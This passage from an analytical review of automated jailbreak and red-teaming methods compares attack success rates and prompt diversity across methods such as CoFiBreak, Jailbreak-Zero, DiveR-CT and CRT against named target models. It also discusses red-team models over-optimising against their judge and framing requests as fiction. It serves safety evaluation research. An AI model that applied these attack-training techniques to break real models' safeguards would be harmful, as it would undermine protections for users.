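Their own method, CoFiBreak, trains a red-team model with a gated sum of rewards. Attacks that are effective enough earn extra reward for using strategies that are rare in their group, and for differing from other attacks when compared with the request removed. The table gives results for the 520 requests in AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. Training did not use Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5-mini, so the attacks on them are transfers.

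| Method | Diversity, request included | Diversity, request removed | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, Claude Opus 4.6 | ASR, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.305 | 0.004 | 93.8% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.406 | 0.193 | 72.7% | 11.3% | 2.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.372 | 0.243 | 86.3% | 24.0% | 4.2% |
| ActorAttack | 0.365 | 0.210 | 28.1% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Crescendo | 0.408 | 0.259 | 85.8% | 36.0% | 17.7% |
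| GOAT | 0.367 | 0.223 | 55.2% | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| X-Teaming | 0.383 | 0.209 | 90.4% | 18.4% | 3.5% |
| TROJail | 0.393 | 0.340 | 65.8% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| SEMA | 0.338 | 0.174 | 97.1% | 24.4% | 26.9% |
| CoFiBreak | 0.372 | 0.363 | 98.8% | 71.0% | 20.0% |

The correction lowered ADV-LLM's score from 0.305 to 0.004, so almost all of its apparent variety came from the list of requests.

When diversity is measured with the request removed, CoFiBreak dominates the other nine methods against both Llama and Claude. Against GPT-5-mini, it shares the frontier with SEMA, which succeeded more often. When the request is included, Crescendo joins CoFiBreak on the frontier against Claude because it has the highest diversity score. On HarmBench, TROJail was slightly more diverse than CoFiBreak even with the request removed (0.366 versus 0.363). Which methods are on the frontier therefore depends on the target,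 the requests and the diversity measure.

CoFiBreak also has an advantage on the main diversity measure because it was trained on a very similar reward. As a separate check, Song and colleagues labelled successful attacks using a list of 397 fine-grained strategies that was not used in training. On three recent targets, CoFiBreak's successful attacks covered 1.6 to 2.0 times as many of these strategies as the same number of successful attacks from SEMA.

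### Stable-GFlowNet's comparison

Kwon and colleagues sampled 1,024 prompts for each method and counted the successes and the unique attacks, meaning clusters of similar successful prompts. The figures are averages over three trials, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | ASR | Unique attacks | Unique attacks per 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 2.5% | 21 | 81 |
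| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2 | 86 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.5% | 5 | 100 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 | 0.3 |
| CRT | 36.8% | 4 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 1.8 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 100 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 | 4.9 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 14 |

On a plot of ASR against unique attacks, only Stable-GFlowNet and the ordinary GFlowNet are on the Pareto frontier. The ordinary GFlowNet is there because its ASR is about one percentage point higher than Stable-GFlowNet's, a difference well within the variation between trials. If the vertical axis shows unique attacks per 100 successes instead, Jailbreak-R1 joins the frontier. The first plot suits a tester who wants the most unique attacks from 1,024 attempts, and the second suits one who can easily make many more attempts.

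Kwon and colleagues took the same number of samples from each method, but the comparison was still uneven. They used the released Jailbreak-R1 model without retraining it on their target. It was also the only red-team model in the comparison with 8 billion parameters, while their own method used one with 1.5 billion. For Rainbow Teaming, they collected prompts from several runs of its archive search, which had already discarded many weaker prompts.

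Stable-GFlowNet's lead was smaller on targets it had not trained against. On Gemma3-4B-Instruct, it found 35 unique attacks, while Rainbow Teaming and Jailbreak-R1 each found 31. On Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, the ordinary GFlowNet had a higher average ASR (32%) than Stable-GFlowNet (15%), but the results varied enormously between trials.

Some of the published transfer results appear to contain an error. For gpt-oss-20B, the table lists 90 unique attacks for Stable-GFlowNet but an ASR of 0.51%, which would mean only about five successes. The ASR must have been reported as a fraction, so the correct figure is presumably 51%.

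### Jailbreak-Zero's objectives

Hu and colleagues, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, replace lists of harmful requests with 14 written safety policies, such as those on violent crime and privacy. The red-team model receives a policy and writes prompts intended to make the target violate it. The researchers score the results on four measures:

- **Average ASR** is the mean success rate across the policies.
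- **Coverage** is the share of policies for which more than 10% of the prompts succeed. Prompts that share too many two-word sequences with an earlier success do not count.
- **Diversity** is the average number of topics among 1,000 successful prompts for each policy. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm identify the topics.
- **Fidelity** measures how much the prompts resemble those of real users. A copy of GPT-2 trained on real prompts calculates how surprising each text is, and the score divides the result for real prompts by the result for generated ones.

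The basic version of Jailbreak-Zero does not train the red-team model. Gemma 3 27B writes 20,000 prompts for each policy, and the researchers keep those that succeed in all five tries. To get more topics, they can show the model an earlier successful prompt while it writes the second half of the prompts and tell it to avoid that topic. This raised the average number of topics from 196.1 to 225.3 but lowered the average ASR from 21.1% to 16.3%.

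### How the training data sets the balance

The other version trains Gemma on pairs of prompts using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred prompt in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In the simplest case, the preferred prompts are 2,000 randomly chosen successes per policy, and the rejected ones are prompts that succeeded at most three times out of five.

If 80% of the successes use one trick, about 80% of preferred prompts chosen at random will use it too, and training will strengthen it. Hu and colleagues counter this by starting with a larger pool of successes and repeatedly deleting one of the two most similar prompts until 2,000 remain. The size of the original pool controls how varied the training data are.

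| Version | Average ASR | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Trained on 2,000 random successes | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Trained on 2,000 kept from 3,000 | 54.9% | 216.1 | 0.441 |
| Trained on 2,000 kept from 5,000 | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| The same, plus 1,000 fidelity pairs | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

In a fidelity pair, both prompts succeed, but the preferred one is more like a real user's.

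Enlarging the pool from 2,000 to 5,000 prompts lowered ASR by 3.7 percentage points and nearly doubled the number of topics. The reward for success and the training algorithm stayed the same, so the selection of examples alone caused both changes. However, the tester must find more than twice as many successful prompts for the larger pool before training starts.

The topic count also depends partly on success. If a policy yields fewer than 1,000 successful prompts, the researchers count topics among the ones it has, so a method that often fails gets a lower score. This may explain some of the difference between the untrained version and the trained ones, but it can't explain all of it, since training on random successes greatly increased ASR while reducing the number of topics.

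### Is Jailbreak-Zero Pareto optimal?

The claim of Pareto optimality rests mainly on the trained version, which is the last in the table. It beats the untrained version on average ASR, diversity and fidelity, and its coverage is higher, at about 86% compared with 64%. The trained version therefore dominates the untrained one, but this comparison doesn't rule out another method that dominates the trained version.

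Jailbreak-Zero's version without fidelity pairs scores higher than its last version on both ASR (52.5% compared with 48.4%) and topics (346.4 compared with 321.0). The last version is undominated only because fidelity is also an objective.

Hu and colleagues also compare the untrained version with other groups' methods, but their main comparisons cover only ASR. On HarmBench, Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 99.5% of requests against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It could try up to 30 prompts per request, selected from 1,000 after tests on two smaller models. These results don't show how diverse the rival methods' prompts were, so those methods can't be placed on the two-axis plot.

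A researcher could test the claim further by running methods such as DiveR-CT and QDRT with the same policies, judge and budget. If none of them dominated Jailbreak-Zero, the claim would be more convincing, but it would still apply only to the methods and settings tried. A pool of 10,000 successes might produce a better version of Jailbreak-Zero. Showing that a method is strictly optimal would require a proof about every possible red-team model.

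### A scatter of methods is not a frontier

OpenRT's results give one point for each method. The undominated points form a frontier for those runs, but they don't show what each method could do at other settings. For example, TreeAttack might trade some of its diversity for more success if it searched fewer branches, or it might gain on both measures from a larger budget.

Small changes in the setup can also move a method on or off the frontier. *FLIRT*, a single-prompt attack method, was more diverse but less successful than the multi-turn method in *FERRET* (2026), so neither dominated the other. When FERRET was limited to a single turn against Llama Maverick, it scored slightly higher than FLIRT on both measures, with an ASR of 13.7% compared with 12.8% and a diversity of 0.275 compared with 0.266.

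A weak correlation across methods does not refute a trade-off within one method. Methods differ in their budgets, models and search algorithms, and a better method can improve both measures at once. The correlation also depends on the target model. Across Song and colleagues' ten methods, the correlation between ASR and diversity with the request removed is about −0.1 against Llama and 0.6 against Claude. The diversity scores are the same for both targets, so the difference comes entirely from the targets.

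Within CoFiBreak, however, more weight on diversity eventually reduced success. Song and colleagues varied the weight on all the diversity rewards together and made five attacks against Llama for each of 30 HarmBench requests. At a weight of 0.25, at least one of the five attacks worked for every request. The share of requests with a successful attack fell to 93.3% (28 requests) at 0.7, the setting used in the main experiments, and to 73.3% (22 requests) at 1.5. Moderate weights made the attacks more varied with little loss of success, and the trade-off became clear only above a weight of about 1.

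Removing the requirement that an attack be effective before it earns a diversity reward had a similar effect. Diversity rose from 0.259 to 0.321, while the success rate of single attacks fell from 66.7% to 41.3%.

Such sweeps are less common than tables with one row per method, and most have few points. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports two runs that differ only in the diversity reward, which show the effect of switching it on but not the shape of the trade-off curve. Zhao and colleagues tried three settings each for DiveR-CT and CRT, which is enough for a matched comparison.

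### Why results from different studies cannot share a plot

Published points cannot reliably be joined into one frontier, because a method's ASR can vary widely between studies. Rainbow Teaming has an ASR of 66.1% in the study by Kwon and colleagues but 0.5% against GPT-5.2 in OpenRT. X-Teaming has 75.5% against GPT-5.2 in OpenRT but only 7.8% against GPT-5-mini in the study by Song and colleagues, even with ten attacks per HarmBench request. The studies used different targets, and Song and colleagues also transferred the attacks to GPT-5-mini from another model.

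Results against the same target model are not comparable if its developer updated it between tests. Hu and colleagues trained their target to refuse earlier attacks and then attacked it again with a newly trained red-team model. After two rounds, Jailbreak-Zero's average ASR had fallen from 48.4% to 39.4%, and its topic count from 321.0 to 306.3. The target had become harder to attack, but comparing the old and new points would suggest that the method had become worse.

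The diversity axes don't match either. Deng and colleagues report 1 − Self-BLEU, while OpenRT reports cosine distance. Both scores usually fall between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.8 on one has no fixed equivalent on the other.

### Hypervolume

When researchers have several operating points per method, they can summarise each frontier by its hypervolume. For two measures, this is the area that the frontier dominates, bounded by a chosen reference point.

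The invented methods from the first section can illustrate how hypervolume is calculated. Method A has an ASR of 0.10 and a diversity of 0.90, B has 0.50 and 0.70, and C has 0.85 and 0.30. With the reference point at zero on both axes, each point dominates a rectangle, and the rectangles overlap. C's rectangle has an area of 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.255. B adds the part of its rectangle above C's, which is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.200, and A adds the part above B's, which is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020. The hypervolume is the total, 0.475.

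Adding method D, at 0.45 and 0.50, leaves the frontier and the hypervolume unchanged because B dominates D. Adding method E, at 0.65 and 0.65, moves the frontier outward and raises the hypervolume to 0.5275.

Testers who use hypervolume still have to decide how much each measure matters. For a method with one point, hypervolume is ASR multiplied by diversity when the reference point is zero on both axes. With OpenRT's figures, PAIR would get 0.385 × 0.787 = 0.303 and Mousetrap 0.975 × 0.174 = 0.170. A tester who considers an ASR below 50% useless could move the reference point to 0.5 on that axis. PAIR would then get 0 and Mousetrap 0.475 × 0.174 = 0.083, which reverses the ranking.

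Trying another setting can increase a method's hypervolume but never reduce it, so a method tested at ten settings has an advantage over one tested at two. A fair comparison would test each method at the same number of settings and repeat each run, since one lucky run can also extend the frontier.

The QD-Score that Wang and colleagues used for QDRT also combines quality and diversity in one number, but it describes one operating point, whereas hypervolume describes a set of them.

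Researchers use multi-objective search to find attack prompts, but they usually pair attack success with a measure other than prompt diversity. *BlackDAN* (2024) searches for prompts that make unsafe output likely and keep the response relevant to the request. It ranks candidates by dominance and, among those of equal rank, favors candidates in less crowded parts of the frontier. *Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for a frontier between ASR and the fluency of the target's response.

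Prompt diversity is harder to use in this kind of search because it can only be measured across a set of prompts. An algorithm would have to compare whole sets of prompts or red-team models, and each point on the frontier could require a separate training run. The computation this requires may explain why comparisons of success and diversity rarely include full curves, let alone hypervolume.

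## How does the operating point change which method looks best?

A red-teaming method tuned for a high attack success rate (ASR) usually looks less diverse than one tuned for a low ASR, even if it would be the more diverse of the two at the same ASR. A matched comparison removes this effect by tuning the methods to about the same ASR before comparing their diversity.

### CRT and DiveR-CT at matched success rates

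Zhao and colleagues compared CRT and DiveR-CT at three levels of attack success rate (ASR). At the high level, CRT's default weight already gave about the same ASR as DiveR-CT, so they retuned the weight only for the middle and low levels. They trained every method for the same number of steps and ran each setting with three random seeds. The table gives averages, with one standard error after the ± sign. In the last four columns, higher scores mean more diversity.

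| Level | Method | ASR | Wording diversity | Vendi score, wording | Mean cosine distance | Vendi score, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Plain reinforcement learning | 0.885 ± 0.014 | 0.037 ± 0.014 | 0.004 ± 0.000 | 0.031 ± 0.007 | 0.010 ± 0.000 |
| High | CRT | 0.868 ± 0.013 | 0.570 ± 0.056 | 0.526 ± 0.154 | 0.360 ± 0.024 | 0.076 ± 0.012 |
| High | DiveR-CT | 0.869 ± 0.007 | 0.746 ± 0.047 | 0.728 ± 0.106 | 0.378 ± 0.012 | 0.110 ± 0.011 |
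| Middle | CRT | 0.692 ± 0.028 | 0.802 ± 0.021 | 0.559 ± 0.149 | 0.363 ± 0.008 | 0.084 ± 0.004 |
| Middle | DiveR-CT | 0.686 ± 0.005 | 0.834 ± 0.024 | 0.964 ± 0.014 | 0.391 ± 0.022 | 0.123 ± 0.012 |
| Low | CRT | 0.444 ± 0.055 | 0.829 ± 0.020 | 0.767 ± 0.113 | 0.355 ± 0.040 | 0.083 ± 0.017 |
| Low | DiveR-CT | 0.485 ± 0.003 | 0.843 ± 0.016 | 0.969 ± 0.010 | 0.402 ± 0.010 | 0.128 ± 0.005 |

DiveR-CT scored higher than CRT on all four diversity measures at all three levels. Their success rates were close at the high and middle levels, but DiveR-CT succeeded more often at the low level. If higher success reduces diversity, the low-level comparison understates DiveR-CT's lead. Linear interpolation between CRT's two lower settings gives a wording diversity of about 0.825 at an ASR of 0.485, which would widen DiveR-CT's lead from 0.014 to about 0.018.

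Many of these leads are small compared with the variation between runs. The one-standard-error ranges overlap in six of the twelve comparisons, including all three for mean cosine distance. With three runs per method, a difference must be about 2.8 times its combined standard error to pass a conventional 5% test. Only the difference in the Vendi score for meaning at the middle level is that large.

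All twelve differences favor DiveR-CT, but they are weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, because the four measures describe the same prompts. If the two methods were equally diverse, DiveR-CT would still lead at all three levels on any given measure about one time in eight. The evidence is clearest on the Vendi score for meaning, where DiveR-CT's lead was more than twice the combined standard error at every level.

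### Comparing different levels

CRT is less diverse than DiveR-CT at every matched ASR, but comparing the two at different ASRs can make CRT look more diverse. For example, CRT's wording diversity is 0.829 at an ASR of 0.444, while DiveR-CT's is 0.746 at an ASR of 0.869.

At the low level, DiveR-CT leads CRT by 0.014 in wording diversity. Raising DiveR-CT's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers its wording diversity by 0.097, which puts CRT ahead by 0.083. That drop comes from the choice of setting, so it doesn't show which method is better.

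The opposite choice of settings exaggerates DiveR-CT's advantage in diversity. With DiveR-CT at an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.485 and CRT at 0.868, DiveR-CT leads by 0.273, but its largest lead at any matched ASR is 0.176.

The reversal occurs only for wording. DiveR-CT at the high level is still more diverse in meaning than CRT at the low level, with a higher mean cosine distance (0.378 compared with 0.355) and a higher Vendi score (0.110 compared with 0.083). Between these two settings, DiveR-CT is therefore clearly better when diversity is measured by meaning, but there is a trade-off when it is measured by wording.

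### Choosing another diversity measure

Even at matched success rates, the ranking can depend on the diversity measure. Zhao and colleagues also calculated distinct-k and entropy-k, which describe how often sequences of k words recur. At the middle level, the results were:

| Measure | CRT | DiveR-CT |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.061 ± 0.004 | 0.069 ± 0.003 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.342 ± 0.008 | 0.343 ± 0.006 |
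| Distinct-3 | 0.673 ± 0.012 | 0.648 ± 0.007 |
| Entropy-1 | 10.911 ± 0.157 | 11.101 ± 0.359 |
| Entropy-2 | 17.951 ± 0.222 | 17.977 ± 0.349 |
| Entropy-3 | 20.416 ± 0.127 | 20.307 ± 0.151 |

CRT leads on both measures for three-word sequences, though neither lead is large enough to rule out chance. The researchers nonetheless write that DiveR-CT consistently outperforms the other methods on these measures, and it does beat CRT in 16 of the 18 comparisons across the three levels.

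DiveR-CT's prompts were also slightly longer than CRT's, and longer prompts tend to lower distinct-k. But length can't be the whole explanation, because DiveR-CT had the higher distinct-1. Its prompts may combine a wider vocabulary with more repeated phrases. Many of the paper's examples open with a similar instruction to use humour or sarcasm, which would fit that pattern.

### How a second judge moves the success axis

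When researchers match two methods on attack success, the match holds only for the judge they used. In Zhao and colleagues' test with a second classifier, described earlier, plain reinforcement learning fell well behind CRT, and DiveR-CT beat CRT at all three levels.

On a plot that used the second classifier for success, DiveR-CT would therefore lie to the right of CRT. Its height is unknown because the researchers reported no diversity scores for the prompts this classifier labeled successful.

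They interpret the falls as over-optimisation, meaning that training had exploited quirks of the first judge. But random disagreement between the judges would produce part of the same pattern. Suppose the second judge reverses the first judge's verdict on a random fifth of the prompts:

- An ASR of 0.87 becomes 0.8 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.72.
- An ASR of 0.44 becomes 0.8 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.46.

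Random disagreement between the judges can lower high success rates and slightly raise low ones, as happened in the experiment, even if no method has exploited the first judge. But it can't explain why two methods with the same ASR under the first judge have very different ASRs under the second. The gap between plain reinforcement learning and CRT is therefore better evidence of over-optimisation than the fall at high success rates.

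It is unclear which classifier produced these results. The main text names da-electra-hatespeech-detection, the apparently Danish model mentioned earlier, while the appendix names roberta-hate-speech-dynabench-r4-target, a hate-speech classifier from Facebook. If the appendix is right, the concern about using a Danish classifier on English text no longer applies.

Changing the training judge also changes which weaknesses a method can find. With Llama Guard 2 as the judge, the researchers set DiveR-CT's threshold to 0.85 to match the other methods' success rates. Its Vendi score for meaning was 0.110, compared with 0.070 for CRT. DiveR-CT was also the only method to find attacks related to cybersecurity, which no method had found with the original judge.

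### The training checkpoint as an operating point

A red-team model's success and diversity change during training, so each checkpoint (a saved state of the model) is a separate operating point. In Tava's experiment, rewarding success alone narrowed the attacks, which shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter.

The red-team model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the target was Phi-4-mini-instruct. In each round, the red-team model trained twice, each time on newly written attacks, and then the target trained once to prefer refusals over harmful answers. Harmless requests in the target's training data discouraged it from refusing everything.

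After each update to the red-team model, Tava had it write eight prompts for each of the 26 test requests, and measured success and diversity as described in the first section. Retained diversity is diversity as a share of its value before training.

Before training, Tava set a criterion for reduced diversity. Retained diversity and its entire 95% interval had to be below 0.75, and success had to have risen by at least 10 percentage points. Further conditions ruled out invalid attacks and a target that refused harmless requests. Tava checked the criterion every four rounds:

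| Round | Run | Retained diversity (95% interval) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 42% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.84 (0.77–0.93) | 4% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.79 (0.71–0.87) | 35% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.67 (0.59–0.754) | 92% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.77 (0.69–0.88) | 38% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.79 (0.70–0.89) | 58% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 85% |
| 12 | 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 58% |
| 12 | 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. Run 1 missed it at round 8 because the upper end of its interval was 0.754.

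The three runs used the same method with different random seeds, which also determined the training requests. A reader who mistook them for three competing methods would see Run 1 beat both others on success and diversity at round 4. At round 8, Run 1 has the highest success but the lowest diversity, and Run 3 beats Run 2 on both measures. At round 12, all three have almost the same diversity and differ mainly in success.

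Runs with the same success rate can still differ in diversity. Run 3 at round 8 and Run 2 at round 12 both succeeded on 58% of requests, but they retained 0.79 and 0.61 of their diversity, and the intervals don't overlap. These intervals account for the choice of test requests but not for variation between training runs, so a matched comparison with one run per method could find a clear difference between two identical methods.

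Diversity also fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. In Run 1, it stayed above its starting value for eight updates, fell to 0.66 at update 16, recovered to 0.83 at update 18 and then fell again. Picking the best-looking checkpoint afterwards can make a method look better than it usually is.

Across the 24 checkpoints, the rank correlation between diversity and success was −0.91, −0.84 and −0.86 in the three runs. Later checkpoints mostly had more success and less diversity. But diversity was correlated about as strongly with the number of updates, so these figures don't show that rising success caused the decline in diversity.

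Tava had seen all three intervals fall below 0.75 at update 22 before deciding, partly because of the budget, to end training after round 12. Stopping on such a result can make the intervals too optimistic, as Tava acknowledges. The round-12 checks also provide little independent confirmation, since 47% to 74% of their texts were the same as at the preceding checkpoint.

Runs with similar retained diversity can still rely on different strategies. At update 24, retained diversity was 0.64 in Run 1 and 0.62 in Run 3. Yet 79% of Run 1's successful training attacks framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical, compared with 32% in Run 3, which also often used three other strategies. A tester who counted strategies would consider Run 3 far more diverse. The strategy labels are approximate because a program assigned each attack to the closest of seven short descriptions.

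### A precedent from text generation

Text generation researchers faced a similar problem when comparing ordinary language models with generative adversarial networks (GANs). An ordinary model learns to predict the next word, while a GAN trains a generator to produce text that a second network can't distinguish from real text. Several groups reported that GANs produced better text, but most of these groups measured only quality.

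Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, tested whether the sampling temperature could explain the difference. A temperature below 1 makes likely words even likelier, which usually raises quality and reduces diversity. Researchers can change it without retraining the model. The table gives quality scores on an artificial task, where lower scores are better:

| Model | Quality score |
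|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The ordinary model was the worst at a temperature of 1.0 and the best at 0.4. Its score improved further at 0.001, but at such a low temperature a model writes the same sequence repeatedly.

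Caccia and colleagues therefore measured quality and diversity at many temperatures, which gave a curve for each model. Earlier results on a dataset of news text had used one point per model and shown no clear winner. The curves showed that the ordinary model was better than the GANs at every level of diversity compared, although one related method matched it on the artificial task. They also found that GAN training sharply reduced the randomness of a model's output. So a GAN's higher quality at the standard temperature could come from a shift along the trade-off rather than from a better model.

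Even with a sweep, which method looks best can depend on the measures used. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) applied the same procedure to a new GAN. The GAN did slightly better than the ordinary model on one measure that combines quality and diversity, but another pair of scores suggested that the ordinary model's text was more diverse. Caccia and colleagues cite this study as support for their conclusion, but its results are more mixed.

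The same check would help interpret a result from Bullwinkel and colleagues. They trained three red-team models for 200 steps each. The first had no control on randomness, the second used the entropy bonus, and the third used OPEFO, the other remedy mentioned earlier, which keeps randomness steady. They then sampled attacks from all three at a temperature of 1.0.

| Training | ASR | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | Mean cosine distance |
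|---|---|---|---|
| No control on randomness | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus increased diversity and lowered ASR by about 10 percentage points. Sampling the model trained without it at a higher temperature might have had the same effect. If so, the bonus only moved the model along its existing trade-off between ASR and diversity. The experiment used one temperature per model, which isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

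A temperature sweep takes less compute than a sweep over weights or thresholds because it needs only new samples, not another training run for each setting. It can't replace those runs, since a higher temperature may only reword strategies the model already uses. In Hong and colleagues' temperature test, plain reinforcement learning produced much less varied prompts than CRT at every temperature.

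### How the budget changes the ranking

The better operating point also depends on how many prompts the tester will send. Suppose a method can expose V different weaknesses. Each prompt succeeds with probability p, and each success exposes one of the V weaknesses, all equally likely. A single prompt then exposes a particular weakness with probability p/V, and N prompts all miss it with probability (1 − p/V)ᴺ. The average number of weaknesses found is:

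V · (1 − (1 − p/V)ᴺ)

The table compares a focused method, with p = 0.9 and V = 50, and a wide-ranging one, with p = 0.5 and V = 500:

| Prompts sent | Focused method | Wide-ranging method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 15.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 41.9 | 47.6 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 316.2 |

The focused method leads with 79 prompts or fewer, and the wide-ranging one leads from 80 onwards. With few prompts, most successes expose a new weakness, so the success rate matters most. As the number of prompts grows, the focused method mainly finds the same weaknesses again.

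A tester who needs only one failure, perhaps to show that a model isn't ready for release, should prefer the method with the highest success rate. The chance of at least one success in N prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which doesn't depend on V. After three prompts, this chance is 99.9% for the focused method and 87.5% for the wide-ranging one. A person should then read the response, because a single error by the judge would cause a false alarm.

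For a broad audit with hundreds or thousands of prompts, diversity is worth a considerably lower attack success rate, provided the successes are spread fairly evenly across weaknesses. If 90% of the wide-ranging method's successes instead fell on 10 of its 500 weaknesses, it would find only about 14.9 weaknesses with 100 prompts, far fewer than the focused method.

The tester can also send 50 prompts from each method, which would find between 52.8 and 54.2 weaknesses on average, depending on how much the two sets overlap. This is more than either method finds with 100 prompts.

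The best method for collecting training data is less certain, because it depends on how many examples it takes to train the target to refuse a kind of attack. After 1,000 prompts, the focused method has about 18 successful attacks per weakness, while the wide-ranging one has about 1.6 for each weakness found.

The available evidence favours diversity once there are enough successes. In the safety-training experiment described in the first section, Zhao and colleagues used the middle settings of CRT and DiveR-CT. They mixed one attack with every two ordinary instructions, so they had no use for more successes than this ratio required. DiveR-CT's data produced the most resistant models, followed by CRT's data and then data from plain reinforcement learning, the method with the highest success rate. But they tried only one setting per method, so the experiment doesn't show which threshold gives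 the best training data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that training a target on a narrow range of attacks may protect it less well against other kinds. Training against their strongest red-team model reduced the target's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a set of role-play jailbreaks unlike the training attacks, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They didn't test whether training against a more diverse red-team model would improve this result.

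The budget should include the prompts used for training. Zhao and colleagues' main runs each sent 512,000 prompts to the target. If every query costs money, a method that needs no training could find more weaknesses on a small budget, unless the tester already has a trained red-team model to reuse.

### What a fair report should contain

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that differences in ASR often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the success rates estimate quantities worth comparing and estimate them accurately.

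A comparison fails the first condition if it sets one method's success on a single attempt against another's best result from several attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this mistake to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A comparison fails the second condition if its judge doesn't apply the intended definition of harm.

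In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, they raised the target's sampling temperature. The average success rate on one attempt stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more spread out. This spread affects the success rate when each prompt gets several attempts. Suppose 40 of 100 prompts always succeed and the rest never do. The success rate is then 40% with one attempt or ten. If every prompt instead succeeds 40% of the time, the rate is still 40% with one attempt but rises to 99.4% with ten.

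A report that compares methods on success and diversity should therefore include:

- the requests or policies tested, the definition of success, and the target's version and sampling settings;
- the judge and cut-off, with results from a second judge that played no part in training and a human check of some responses;
- the number of attempts per request, and how the researchers chose among the responses;
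- several operating points for each method, including any that did badly, and the number of settings tried;
- diversity scores for equal numbers of successful prompts, covering wording, meaning and strategy, with at least one measure that no method trained on;
- the rule for choosing a checkpoint, which the researchers should set before training;
- the results of each run, and whether the intervals cover differences between runs;
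- the number of prompts sent to the target, including during training, and the number of different weaknesses found at several budgets.

The number of settings tried matters because researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. Caccia and colleagues tuned the losing method more, giving their GAN 300 trials and the ordinary model 50, which makes the ordinary model's win more convincing.

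The conclusion should also name the operating point. For example, Zhao and colleagues' results support the conclusion that, at an ASR of about 0.69 against a GPT-2 target, DiveR-CT had a higher Vendi score for meaning than CRT (0.123 compared with 0.084, three runs each), while CRT had a slightly larger share of distinct three-word sequences.
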